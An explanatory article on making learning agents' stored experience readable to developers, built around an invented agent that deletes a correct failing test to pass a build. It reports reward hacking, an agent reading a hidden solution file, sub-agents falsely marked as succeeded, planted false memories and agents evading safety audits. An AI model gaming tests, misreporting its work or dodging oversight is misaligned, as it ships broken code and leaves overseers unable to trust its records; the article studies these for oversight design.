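# Making the concepts and case memories of learning agents readable to developers

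## What a learning agent stores, and why developers want to read it

A learning agent is a system that acts in an environment and changes its later behaviour based on what happened. Examples include a program that improves at chess by playing and a household robot that learns where its owner keeps the cups. Most recent work concerns agents that run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text and that developers connect to tools such as a file editor or a terminal. Any learning agent must store something from one occasion to the next. Developers often want to read what it stores, but much of the time they cannot.

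A learning agent can keep its experience in its network's parameters, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output and that change with further training. It can also keep experience in a separate store, which the model consults on later tasks. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) examines four agents (ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory) that learn entirely through a separate store while their parameters stay unchanged. According to Du's survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most deployed agents favour stores outside the parameters because a fact such as a user's birthday is hard to locate in the parameters and even harder to remove.

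Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write the process down in general form. At step $t$ the agent has an observation $o_t$, a task $Q$ and a memory $M_t$. It first retrieves whatever in the memory bears on the situation, and then chooses an action by its policy $\pi$, which in practice is the language model together with its prompts:

$$m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q).$$

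The episode produces tool outputs, reasoning and test results, together written $\phi_t$. An operator $F$ extracts candidate entries from this material, and a second operator $E$ works them into the store, so that $M_{t+1} = E(F(M_t, \phi_t))$. $E$ may merge duplicates, settle contradictions and discard what looks useless. Hu and colleagues leave the structure of $M$ open. It can be a text file, a database of vectors or a graph, and the equations do not require that a person can read it.

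A learning agent may contain activations, concepts and cases. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of a neural network produces for a given input. A concept is a category or property, named or not, that the agent distinguishes and uses to make decisions. *On the concept of concept in the context of autonomous agents* (1995) treats having a concept as a matter of degree, so that the more functions the concept serves, and the better it serves them, the more fully the agent has it. A case is a record of one past episode that includes the situation, what the agent did and how it turned out. The agent's case base is the collection of cases it searches when it meets a new problem. The term comes from case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one.

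A store is inspectable if a developer can find an entry in it, understand the entry, check it against evidence and correct it. A developer can easily have some of these abilities without the others.

### One lesson in three forms

A software-repair agent might have the job of getting a project's build to pass. The build compiles the code and runs the project's automatic tests, and it fails if any test fails. When a test of invoice rounding fails, the agent edits the rounding code twice without success, then deletes the test. The build passes. But the test was right and the rounding code was wrong, so customers' invoices now come out a cent short. The agent's only feedback was the passing build, and it has learned from that.

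The episode is invented, but coding tools do delete tests. In *Persistent Prompting*, the software developer Kent Beck (2025) lists "never delete tests" among the instructions he is tired of repeating to his coding tool. In *Genie Wants to Leap*, he writes that this happens in large restructurings of code, when small changes pile up until the tool is stuck and it deletes tests or fakes an implementation in order to "succeed". Counts suggest that the behaviour is rare. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 472 performance fixes in which coding agents had changed test files and found 3 that removed tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps by four coding agents and found no added marker that makes the build skip a test, and no version that passed while the original tests failed. A low rate is less reassuring for a learning agent, because the agent can store a single episode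 and retrieve it many times.

Suppose first that the agent keeps the episode as a case:

> Situation: build fails on branch "billing"; 1 of 412 tests fails (invoice rounding).
> Action: edited the rounding code twice, no effect; deleted the failing test.
> Outcome: build passes, 411 of 411 tests.

A developer can find the entry by searching for "deleted", check each line against the project's version history, and make a correction in a minute. Anyone who knows what tests are for will understand what went wrong. But although every line is true, the entry doesn't indicate that the test was right, and the outcome still reads as a success.

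The agent may instead store the concept "this test is unreliable". Agents often condense episodes in this way. In Du's example, a user's three corrections to a date format become one entry about the format the user prefers. A developer would understand the entry about the test at once, but could easily accept it as an ordinary fact about the project, because many projects do have unreliable tests. The entry leaves out the deletion and the evidence, so the developer would have to run the test again and study the rounding code to check it. The agent may also have learned to treat tests that survive two edits as removable without storing a label for that concept. The developer would then have no entry to find and would see only a pattern in what the agent does.

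The third form is a vector of activations, say 0.82, −1.37, 0.05 and several thousand more numbers, which the network produced while it processed the episode. Activations normally disappear after the computation, but some systems save them and feed them back later as "latent memory". *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) explains that non-textual memory acts directly on the model's computation, so the model doesn't have to reread its history as text. A developer can see that the vector exists, when the agent saved it, and which other saved vectors are close to it, but can't tell from the numbers that the episode involved a test or a deletion. The developer can delete the whole vector, but can't remove only the mistaken part unless an activation reader, a tool that turns activations into words or labels, first identifies that part correctly.

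An agent can store the same lesson in all three forms at once, as a case in its case base, a concept in a file of notes and activations in a cache. If a developer repairs only the case, the other two copies stay unchanged.

### What developers want from reading it

The first use is debugging. A developer who does not understand why an agent did something can hardly repair it, and Meyer, Hesenius and Gruhn (2020), in *Using Concepts to Understand Intelligent Agents*, turn to concepts for that understanding. Memory makes debugging harder because it adds places where a fault can lie. Suppose the repair agent deletes a second test, months later and in another part of the code. Du distinguishes four possible origins of such an error: the agent never recorded the relevant fact, a summary lost it, retrieval brought up the wrong record, or the model reasoned badly about the right one. Du recommends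 logging every memory operation and giving developers tools to rerun the failed episode with altered memory. Such a rerun is also possible when the memory is stored as vectors, but the developer would hardly know what to alter. All 12 developers interviewed for *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also wanted to view and edit the memory that their coding agents were using.

Developers also want to correct wrong lessons, and a wrong lesson tends to keep the agent from finding evidence against it. Du points out that if an agent concludes that some service always fails with a certain setting, it will avoid the setting and never learn otherwise. The repair agent is in a worse position because each test it deletes produces a passing build, which is stored as another success. *Hippo* (2026), which proposes a memory system for agents, has its agent reflect only on attempts that fail or that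 succeed for the wrong reasons. Deleting a test to pass the build clearly counts as succeeding for the wrong reason, but something or somebody has to notice that.

An agent's memory of past success can mislead it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of that year, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, took the action that had scored well in the past but now harmed the interests of the user or the business. For example, a service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for because past refunds had received good ratings. The experimenters wrote the histories by hand to make the shortcut tempting, so the figure shows that models are susceptible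 but not how often this happens in real use.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) let models build up their own history over ten consecutive games of Wordle. The models kept everything from earlier games in memory, and the solution was in a hidden file. Three models, with 20 runs each, sometimes found the file, and a model that had read it once almost always read it again in later games. Two other models never opened it. Memory may not be the only cause of the repetition, since the runs in which a model found the file may be the ones in which it was already inclined to look. Either way, developers most need to catch the first memory entry that shows a model reading the file.

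Anyone who can get text in front of the repair agent, through a bug report for instance, might also plant a false record in which an earlier agent deleted the login tests and the build passed. That record would look exactly like a genuine one. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, raises this possibility by pointing to a known weakness of language models, which is that a prompt containing enough well-chosen examples can override the training that keeps a model harmless. A handful of recalled episodes works much as examples in a prompt do, and DeChant notes that such a collection could come together by accident or through the efforts of a bad actor. To detect a planted record, the developer has to check it against something outside the store, such as the version history, which would show that no such deletion took place.

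The last reason is oversight over long periods. DeChant argues that no one can watch everything an agent does over weeks of work on a power grid or a large codebase, so people will have to rely on the agent's own record of its actions. A readable case base would let a reviewer check once a month which tests had disappeared and why, though the answer would be only as reliable as the record.

### DeChant's risks and principles

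DeChant's paper is about episodic memory, which psychologists define as memory of particular events a person took part in. The closest equivalent in a learning agent is a case base. The four risks he sets out are forecasts based on human psychology and other people's experiments with language models, and he reports no experiment of his own. He had little else to draw on at the time, and even in April 2026 *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) described the safety implications of such memories as largely unexplored.

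The first risk is deception. An agent can deny everything without remembering anything, but to keep up a lie over many stages it needs a record of what it did and what it told people. A repair agent that falsely reported the rounding fault as fixed would have to repeat that claim at the next review. In support, DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But a scratchpad is a poor substitute for a memory of past events, as DeChant more or less concedes by calling it crude, and the result may well be due more to reasoning than to memory.

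Another risk is unwanted retention. An agent may keep information against its user's wishes and pass it on to other people, companies or governments. If the rounding test used a real customer's invoice, the case record may now contain it. A further risk is situational awareness, meaning an agent's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether somebody is testing it. From a long enough case base, the repair agent could work out that reviewers restore deleted tests before a release but seldom at other times. DeChant gives the example of an agent that learns when safety audits happen and evades them.

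Unpredictability is the risk that later evidence supports best. Nobody can know in advance which episodes an agent will collect or what it will conclude from them. DeChant imagines a robot that sees its owner fetch sugar from the flat next door and later walks in there by itself, having missed that the owner asked permission. The repair agent could make the same mistake if it saw a maintainer delete an obsolete test and recorded the deletion without the discussion that preceded it. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary repair tasks, then gave it requests for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests before the exercise and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. Because the strategies came from ordinary repair work, a developer who read them one by one might have found nothing to object to, which is a problem for anyone who expects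 reading alone to make a memory safe.

Against these risks DeChant proposes four principles.

Users should be able to interpret an agent's memories, either directly, as text, images or video, or indirectly, through a system that can produce accurate summaries and answers from compressed records. A developer can read the repair agent's case directly. Its activation vector could be indirectly interpretable if a developer could ask "has this agent ever removed a test to get a build through?" and rely on the answer.

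Users should be able to add and delete memories. A developer could delete the case of the rounding test, or keep it and mark it as a warning. The developer could also add an episode that the agent never went through, in which an agent repairs the rounding code and leaves the test alone. DeChant allows for both positive and negative examples like these.

Memories should be detachable from the rest of the system. If a lesson has also been trained into the parameters, deleting the case leaves the behaviour in place, and DeChant notes that the known techniques for making a network unlearn something are not yet reliable. With a detachable case base, the developer can also disconnect it, present the same failing build, and see whether the agent still deletes the test. DeChant acknowledges that human memory is spread over much of the brain and that some of its usefulness may depend on this, so detachable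 memory may be less useful.

The agent should not be able to edit its memories. An agent whose reward depends on its own report could otherwise raise that reward by changing the record, for instance by replacing "deleted the failing test" with "repaired the rounding code". Of the four, this requirement is the hardest to reconcile with current practice. The agent has to write the record in the first place, as DeChant grants, and in the scheme of Hu and colleagues the operator $E$ keeps merging and discarding entries for as long as the agent runs. This maintenance matters because, as *Hippo* reports, accumulating experience without consolidating it can eventually make an agent perform worse than the same agent with no memory at all. One compromise, whose parts appear in Du's survey, is to keep the raw records intact, let the agent write its lessons separately, and require each lesson to cite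 the episodes behind it. The lesson "This test is unreliable" would then include a pointer to the episode in which the agent deleted the test, and a developer could follow it.

### Three views

Developers and researchers hold roughly three views on how readable an agent's memory should be from the start. Some think the agent should store everything as readable cases, notes and named concepts, because a developer can then correct the same entries that the agent consults. Others think it should store whatever performs best, which may well be numbers, and that developers should judge it by its behaviour. A third group thinks the agent should store numbers, and that other tools should translate them into words when somebody needs to know what they mean. Which view is right depends on how much a readable store reduces performance or speed or adds to storage, whether the readable entries determine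 the agent's behaviour, and whether people who read a wrong entry notice the error. For example, the entry about the unreliable test may be what leads the agent to delete tests, or something else may cause the deletions while the entry sits in a file.

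## Storing experience as cases and notes that people can read

The main argument for readable storage is that developers can correct mistakes directly. If the repair agent keeps its lessons as cases and notes in ordinary language, a developer can edit the entries that the agent itself uses, and a correction takes effect the next time the agent retrieves the entry, without retraining. The developer doesn't need a tool to translate the entry, so no mistranslation can mislead them. Developers also have good tools for text, such as search, version control and code review, which work as well on an agent's notes as on its code.

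Storing experience as readable text need not reduce an agent's performance. Language models already take text as input, and agents with text memories have scored well on demanding benchmarks without any change to the model's parameters. A developer can also give the same notes to a newer model. The main weakness is that a readable entry can still be wrong, and in most current systems the agent writes the entries itself.

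### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

Researchers developed this kind of storage long before language models. CYRUS, one of the first programs to use it, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) describe a four-step cycle that such programs share. They illustrate it with a doctor who sees a patient with the same important symptoms as someone he treated two weeks earlier and starts from that earlier diagnosis.

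To retrieve a case, the program picks out the relevant features of the new problem, finds stored cases that match them well enough and selects the best one. It then reuses the old solution by copying it or adapting it to the differences between the two problems. To revise the result, it tries the solution in the real world or submits it to a teacher, and repairs it if it fails. Finally, it retains whatever is likely to help later, as a new case or as a change to an existing one. After a failure, the program should also identify and store the reason.

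Aamodt and Plaza note that it is usually easier to learn by keeping a concrete experience than by generalising from it. Concrete records also help a developer who has to check the store. "Deleted the failing test; build passes" is a much weaker claim than "this test is unreliable", and the developer can confirm it in the version history.

Programs differ most in how they judge similarity. Some compare surface features only, while others use general knowledge of the subject. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, stored a causal explanation with each diagnosis and could match patients by their underlying condition. A simple surface measure gives each feature a weight $w_i$ and divides the weights of the matching features by the sum of all the weights:

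$$\text{sim}(q,c) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i(q,c)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ of the new problem $q$ matches the case $c$, and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the repair agent encounters another failing build. A test in the shipping module expects one delivery charge, but the code produces another. The case base contains the invoice episode (case A) and an episode in which the agent properly repaired a crash in the shipping module (case B).

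| Feature | Weight | New problem | Case A: deleted the test | Case B: repaired the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.2 | Python | Python | Python |
| Module | 0.3 | shipping | billing | shipping |
| Error type | 0.5 | wrong amount | wrong amount | crash |
| Similarity | | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Case A matches on language and error type, so it scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Case B matches on language and module and scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The agent follows case A and deletes the test.

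A developer can redo this sum by hand to see why case A ranked first, and then choose among several fixes. Removing case A would make case B the best match, and the agent would repair the code. Giving the module more weight than the error type would also put B first, but it would change retrieval for every other problem too. The developer could instead keep case A and mark its outcome as a failure. The formula would still rank A first, since it doesn't use outcomes, but the agent would treat the case as a warning. That may be the better fix, because an agent with no record of the episode could easily make the same mistake again.

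The original fault lies in the revise step, where the agent treated a passing build as sufficient proof of a good solution and so retained the case. Writing the case in plain language did not prevent the mistake, but it gave the developer a way to discover it.

### Learning which case to retrieve

Somebody has to choose the weights in a formula like this one, and the right choice is rarely obvious. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, let the agent learn which cases to retrieve and leave the language model itself frozen, meaning that its parameters never change. Each case is a triple $(s_i, a_i, r_i)$ of state, action and reward. In their agent, which researches questions on the web, these are the task, the plan the agent made for it, and a 1 or 0 for success or failure. The agent's behaviour is then

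$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\, p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c).$$

Here $M$ is the bank of cases, $\mu$ is the probability that the agent retrieves case $c$ in state $s$, and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is the probability that the language model takes action $a$ after reading the state and the case. As an invented example, suppose the repair agent retrieves case A with probability 0.9 and case B with probability 0.1, and the model deletes the test with probability 0.8 after reading A and 0.1 after reading B. The agent then deletes the test with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If a developer removes case A, the agent always retrieves B and the probability falls to 0.1.

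All the learning happens in $\mu$. Zhou and colleagues train it to earn reward, with a bonus of weight $\alpha$ for varying which cases it retrieves, and they derive the best possible retrieval policy:

$$\mu^*(c \mid s, M) \propto e^{Q^*(s,M,c)/\alpha}.$$

$Q^*$ is the value of retrieving case $c$, including the reward the agent can expect afterwards. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", and dividing each case's number by the total for the whole bank gives its probability. The agent nearly always retrieves the most valuable case when $\alpha$ is small, and spreads its retrievals over more cases as $\alpha$ grows. The working system simplifies this by treating planning as a single step, so a small neural network only has to estimate the probability that a given case will lead to success on a given task. The agent then reads the few cases with the highest estimates. A second version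 picks the cases whose task descriptions are most similar to the new task's, without learning anything about retrieval.

The full agent correctly answered 79.40% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools. On GAIA's validation questions, it scored 87.88% when one correct answer in three attempts was enough, and 70.91% with a single attempt. These scores also depend on the search tools and the underlying models, so comparisons with the case bank switched off better measure how much the cases help. On DeepResearcher, a collection of seven question sets, the share of answers that a grading model accepted rose from 72.2% to 80.4% with cases. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, it rose from 17.4% to 24.4%. Cases also raised scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on three question sets that had contributed nothing to the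 bank.

Another of their experiments is less encouraging. Over five rounds on DeepResearcher, the agent with learned retrieval improved from 80.46% to 85.44%, while the agent without cases improved from 78.65% to 84.47%. The final difference is under one point, and something other than stored cases must explain the second agent's improvement. Learned retrieval finished only 0.59 points ahead of plain similarity. Zhou and colleagues attribute the flattening to the small training set, whose roughly 3,000 questions soon stop supplying new kinds of case. Cases probably help, but the two experiments give different estimates of how much.

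On DeepResearcher, the agent's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 59.9 with no cases, 63.6 with one, 64.5 with four and 63.9 with 32. Since four cases gave the best of these scores, a developer checking one decision has about four cases to read.

Learned retrieval makes the agent somewhat less readable. The developer can read the four cases but can't redo a sum to see why the network chose them. It could also make the repair agent worse. Every deleted test produces a passing build and so a reward of 1, which would train the network to favour retrieving case A. Removing A wouldn't undo what the network had learned, and it would probably favour the next case that resembled A.

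### Keeping the history of each case

A case on its own gives a developer little to check it against. Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes an agent that runs continuously for weeks and links each case to a log of the work that produced it. A case consists of a problem, a solution and an outcome, and the system also counts how often the agent has retrieved it and how often the attempt then succeeded. From these counts it computes a utility:

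$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{retrievals} + 2}.$$

A new case's utility starts at 0.5 and rises or falls with experience. The retrieval score weights similarity of meaning at 0.40; shared words at 0.25; utility, matching fields and subject area at 0.10 each; and recency at 0.05. The agent reads at most four cases, a limit Brady takes from Zhou and colleagues.

With these weights, correcting an outcome changes retrieval little. If the repair agent had retrieved case A three times and recorded three successes, the case's utility would be 4/5. Relabelling all three as failures would lower its utility to 1/5, but its total score by only 0.06. The correction would reorder cases whose total scores were already close, but the agent would still retrieve case A in other situations.

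Brady tested retrieval on 800 artificial cases and 200 queries. On average, 95.6% of the four cases retrieved for each query were relevant, versus 92.0% for a method that compared only meaning. Relevance depended partly on sharing keywords with the query, which favours a method that matches keywords, as Brady acknowledges. All the cases also had identical histories, so the test could not measure whether tracking outcomes helps.

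The log is the more distinctive part. The system only adds lines to its memory files, and it works out its current state by replaying them from the beginning. It also saves the whole memory folder to version control, every five minutes by default. A developer can list the cases that appeared between two dates, trace any of them to the step that created it, or restore the agent as it was on a given day. For example, Brady reconstructs one piece of work from 28 March 2026 without access to the running system, finding six calls to language models and five to tools over 56 seconds. For the repair agent, a log like this would connect case A to the two failed edits and the deletion, which a reviewer would need to know about to doubt the word "passes".

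Brady ran one copy of the agent for 23 days with one operator, and presents the results as illustrations. One of them closely resembles the invoice episode. The main agent had been giving programming jobs to a sub-agent, which kept failing. When the main agent reviewed five of these jobs, it found from the logged tool calls that four had the status "succeeded" although the sub-agent had only announced what it would do and had never run any code. The agent carried out this review itself, and Brady did not systematically check how accurate such diagnoses were.

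### Lessons as documents and as code

Many agents condense their cases into general lessons, which are shorter but further from the evidence. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song et al., 2026) describes a system that searches the log of each finished task for known kinds of failure, such as a timeout, an endless loop or output in the wrong format. It then writes a rule in plain language, for instance that the agent should recheck the format of each field. Other agents can read the rule and avoid the mistake, but they would also inherit a wrong rule. A deleted test would not match any of the failure types the paper lists, because the build still passes.

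The simplest store of this kind is the memory file of a coding agent. Anthropic's Claude Code reads a text file called CLAUDE.md when a session starts, and OpenAI's Codex reads one called AGENTS.md. Developers typically write these files by hand and keep them with the project's code, so colleagues can review changes to them like any other change. Kent Beck's "never delete tests" is a typical line. The line goes into the prompt for every task, not only when a similarity score selects it, but because it is only text, nothing forces the model to obey it. An agent with permission to edit the project's files can usually edit the memory file too.

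*Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes ChartMind, a system that teaches data-analysis agents when to draw a chart and when to rely on numbers. A builder agent writes the lessons by comparing attempts at the same task, and a separate working agent uses them but can't change them. Each lesson is a document with a name, a description and a category. The working agent sees the descriptions first, then chooses which documents to open. It attempted each of 174 tasks five times, sometimes with charts and sometimes without. A language model scored the answers and labelled the important steps as helpful, ineffective or harmful.

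A validation gate stands between the builder and the store. If $Q(\mathcal{E})$ is the agent's score on separate validation tasks when it uses the documents $\mathcal{E}$, a proposed revision $\widetilde{\mathcal{E}}$ replaces the current version only if

$$Q(\widetilde{\mathcal{E}}) > Q(\mathcal{E}).$$

The gate accepted 8 of 30 proposals, and the validation score rose from 72.5 to 85.4. Each round used only 12 validation tasks, so some of the eight were probably accepted partly by luck. But the documents also helped on tasks that were not used for selection. On a benchmark of analytical reports, the weakest of four models scored 54.3 without the documents, 56.7 with documents that had bypassed the gate, and 59.8 with the gated ones, so more than half of the gain depended on the gate. The other three models gained between 1.7 and 2.6 points from the same documents. Since a single model had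 built the documents, this supports the claim that text carries over from one model to another. The gains were smaller on questions with exact answers, where two of the four models improved by 0.2 points or less.

Code is a stricter form of note, because a computer can run it. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) presents OCM, a system whose agent writes what it learns as Python programs.

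One set of programs defines the objects in the agent's world and how they behave, and a second set records procedures that use those definitions. For example, when the agent learned to make glazed terracotta in a crafting game, it stored the recipe for the intermediate product as an object, with a function that checks whether the ingredients are in the right places. It stored the steps as a procedure. After each episode the agent proposes changes, and the system accepts them only if every stored procedure still runs.

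In *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks*, the agent succeeded on 49.6% of 117 crafting tasks with this check and 39.3% without it. A plain agent with no lasting memory succeeded on 41.0%, so unchecked notes were apparently no better than none, although those two results differ by only two tasks. Rules in ordinary language did better than code on household tasks, where ExpeL, which stores its lessons as such rules, succeeded 60.1% of the time and OCM 41.7%.

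A program that runs can still be wrong, as the paper acknowledges. A procedure that deletes any test that has survived two edits would run without errors. But a developer can write the missing requirement as code that a computer can enforce, such as a check that a project has as many tests after a repair as before it.

### Notes that the agent writes itself

Applied strictly, DeChant's fourth principle, that AI agents should not be able to edit memories, would rule out several of these designs. Memento comes closest to satisfying it, because in its equations the agent adds each case once and never changes it. On the benchmarks, the reward comes from comparing the answer with a known correct one, which an agent working in a company does not have. OCM is furthest from satisfying the principle, because its agent replaces old definitions with new ones of the same name. ChartMind gives write access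 to the builder, which is also an AI agent, but not to the working agent. Developers have three main ways to limit the damage from agents writing to memory.

Append-only logs preserve earlier entries. If the repair agent later falsified its record of the deletion, the earlier line would remain and a developer could compare the two. This protection holds only if the agent can't alter the log by other means, so it's worth keeping a copy on a machine the agent can't reach. The log also doesn't ensure that the first entry is true. In Springdrift, a language model writes the case and its outcome after each piece of work, and any false account it wrote would stay in the log.

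Permanent logs also conflict with another of DeChant's principles, that users should be able to delete memories. The system can easily remove case A from the current state by adding a line to the log that records the removal. But if the case contains a real customer's invoice, the customer will also want the original line deleted from the log and from every saved copy. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping personal data in a separate file and storing only a reference to it in the log.

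Admission rules decide what enters the store in the first place. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, score each candidate memory $m$ on five factors between 0 and 1:

$$S(m) = w_1 U + w_2 C + w_3 N + w_4 R + w_5 T.$$

$U$ is a language model's estimate of how useful the memory will be, and $C$ measures how closely the memory's wording matches something in the conversation. $N$ is high if the store contains nothing similar, $R$ falls as the information ages, and $T$ is higher for lasting kinds of information, such as preferences, than for passing ones, such as moods. The system admits the memory if the score reaches a threshold. It learns the weights and the threshold from examples whose labels come from people or a benchmark. A developer can read the learned weights and threshold and see which factor decided a given case.

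On a benchmark of long conversations, the rule admitted 97.2% of the memories that belonged in the store, but only 41.7% of what it admitted belonged there. The best competing system admitted all the right memories, but only 37.1% of its admissions were correct. The rule is an improvement, but a developer reading its store would still find more unwanted entries than wanted ones. The type of information was the most important factor. Removing it lowered F1, which combines the two percentages, from 0.583 to 0.476, while removing the check against the conversation lowered F1 only to 0.568.

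That check would also let through the note "this test is unreliable" if the agent had written during the episode that the test seemed unreliable, because the note would match the conversation almost word for word. The rule for contradictions could also undo a developer's correction. When a new memory closely resembles an old one but differs in content, the system merges the two in favour of the new one if it scores higher. Suppose a developer has corrected the note to "this test is reliable", and months later the agent fails the test again and writes a new note calling it unreliable. The new note would have the advantage of being more recent and could replace the correction. Developers can prevent this by marking their own entries as ones the agent may not overwrite.

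Validation gates test a note by its effects, which makes them the strongest of the three checks, as long as the score measures what developers care about. If a gate for the repair agent counted passing builds, the lesson "delete a test that survives two edits" would raise the score and be accepted. An agent that writes the tests for its own notes, as OCM's agent does, can similarly get a faulty procedure accepted by weakening the test. The gate should instead run the project's original tests on the repaired code, using a copy of the tests that neither the working agent nor the builder can change, so that the deleted invoice test would still run and fail.

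## Building agents around named concepts and example situations

A coding agent can read "never delete tests" in its memory file and still delete one. To tie behavior to what developers can read, some researchers build agents whose every choice passes through named concepts, written rules or example situations. A developer who changes one of these changes what the agent does. The approach also suits agents that have no use for written notes, such as programs that play video games from screen pixels.

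Somebody has to supply the concepts or examples, though, which is a lot of work for a large task. The agent also has trouble when it needs a distinction that nobody supplied. Designers can add a separate channel that lets the agent use such distinctions, but developers usually can't read the information that passes through it.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts through which a model's decision has to pass. Researchers built models of this kind in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with modern networks. One network, $g$, turns an input $x$ into scores for $k$ concepts, and another, $f$, turns the scores into a decision:

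$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

One of their tasks is to grade the severity of arthritis from a knee x-ray. The ten concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Because $f$ receives only the ten scores, a doctor can see everything the grade depends on, as long as the scores carry no more information than their names suggest.

To train the two networks together, Koh and colleagues minimise the sum

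$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

Here $y^{(i)}$ is the correct decision for training example $i$, and $c_j^{(i)}$ is the correct value of concept $j$. $L_Y$ measures the error in the decision, $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ determines how much the concept errors count. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer contains $k$ numbers with no particular meaning. A large $\lambda$ keeps the scores close to their labels, even if other values would help $f$ make better decisions. Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for the knee task and to 0.01 for a second task, identifying bird species in photographs from 112 attributes such as wing colour. A stricter method trains the networks separately. $g$ learns from the concept labels and $f$ from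 the correct concept values, so errors in the decision don't affect what the scores mean.

The main attraction is that a person can overwrite a score. Suppose the repair agent has a bottleneck of three concepts, and $f$ multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. A total $t$ gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-t})$ that the agent deletes the failing test. For the invoice test, the invented numbers might be these:

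| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution | After the overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result varies between identical runs | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Tests a feature the project has dropped | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Agrees with the specification | −3 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | | | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| Probability of deletion | | | 0.85 | 0.27 |

The agent is about to delete the test, mainly because it treats the test as unreliable. A developer runs the test ten times, sees the same failure every time and sets the first score to 0, which lowers the probability of deletion from 0.85 to 0.27. If the developer also looks up the rounding rule and sets the third score to 1, the probability falls to 0.03.

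In many models, concept scores are raw numbers with no fixed range, so a developer can't just enter 0 for "absent" or 1 for "present". According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the usual solution is to enter the 5th percentile of the concept's typical scores for "absent" and the 95th for "present".

An overwrite corrects only one decision. It leaves the network $g$ unchanged, so $g$ will probably mislabel the next test of the same kind, whereas an edited case keeps its new wording. To make the fix last, the developer has to add the corrected labels to the training data and retrain $g$, or change a weight in $f$, which would affect every other decision too.

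The overwrite also depends on the bottleneck being the decision network's only source of information. Koh and colleagues point out that many networks predict concepts alongside the decision, from the same internal layers. Changing a concept score in such a network would not change the decision. In other designs, the decision network receives both the concepts and the original input, so it can still find evidence for a concept in the input after a developer has overwritten the score.

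Both of their tasks needed concept labels for every training example. Radiologists rated the 36,369 examples in the knee data. The labels for the 11,788 bird photographs were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph received it, even those that don't show the wings. For the repair agent, someone would have to label each of thousands of failed builds according to whether the test was unreliable, obsolete or correct.

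Later methods reduce this work. According to *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed in 2023 how to convert a layer of an already trained network into a bottleneck using concept labels for only a small part of the data. Vandenhirtz and colleagues modelled how the concepts vary together, so one corrected score can be used to infer how related scores should change. For instance, if the developer marks a test as agreeing with the specification, the score for "tests a feature the project has dropped" should probably go down.

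Labelling concepts in advance seems to produce better ones than searching for them later. When Koh and colleagues used a simple probe to find the bird attributes in an ordinary network's activations, the average error was 9.3%, compared with 3.1% for the jointly trained bottleneck. But a concept's score can agree with the labels without responding to the right part of the input, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) presents evidence that this often happens.

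### What a bottleneck exposed in Pong

Grading knee x-rays and identifying birds are classification tasks with a correct answer for each input. An agent that learns by reward learns only from its score, and it may score well for the wrong reasons. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built bottlenecks into agents that play Atari video games and found an agent that did this in Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth.

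Their agents, called SCoBots, decide in three steps. An extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position, size and colour. A fixed set of readable functions then computes relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. Finally, an action selector chooses a move. If $s_t$ is the recent screen images, $\Omega_t$ the objects, $\Gamma_t$ the relations and $a_t$ the action, the whole agent is

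$$s_t \rightarrow \Omega_t \rightarrow \Gamma_t \rightarrow a_t.$$

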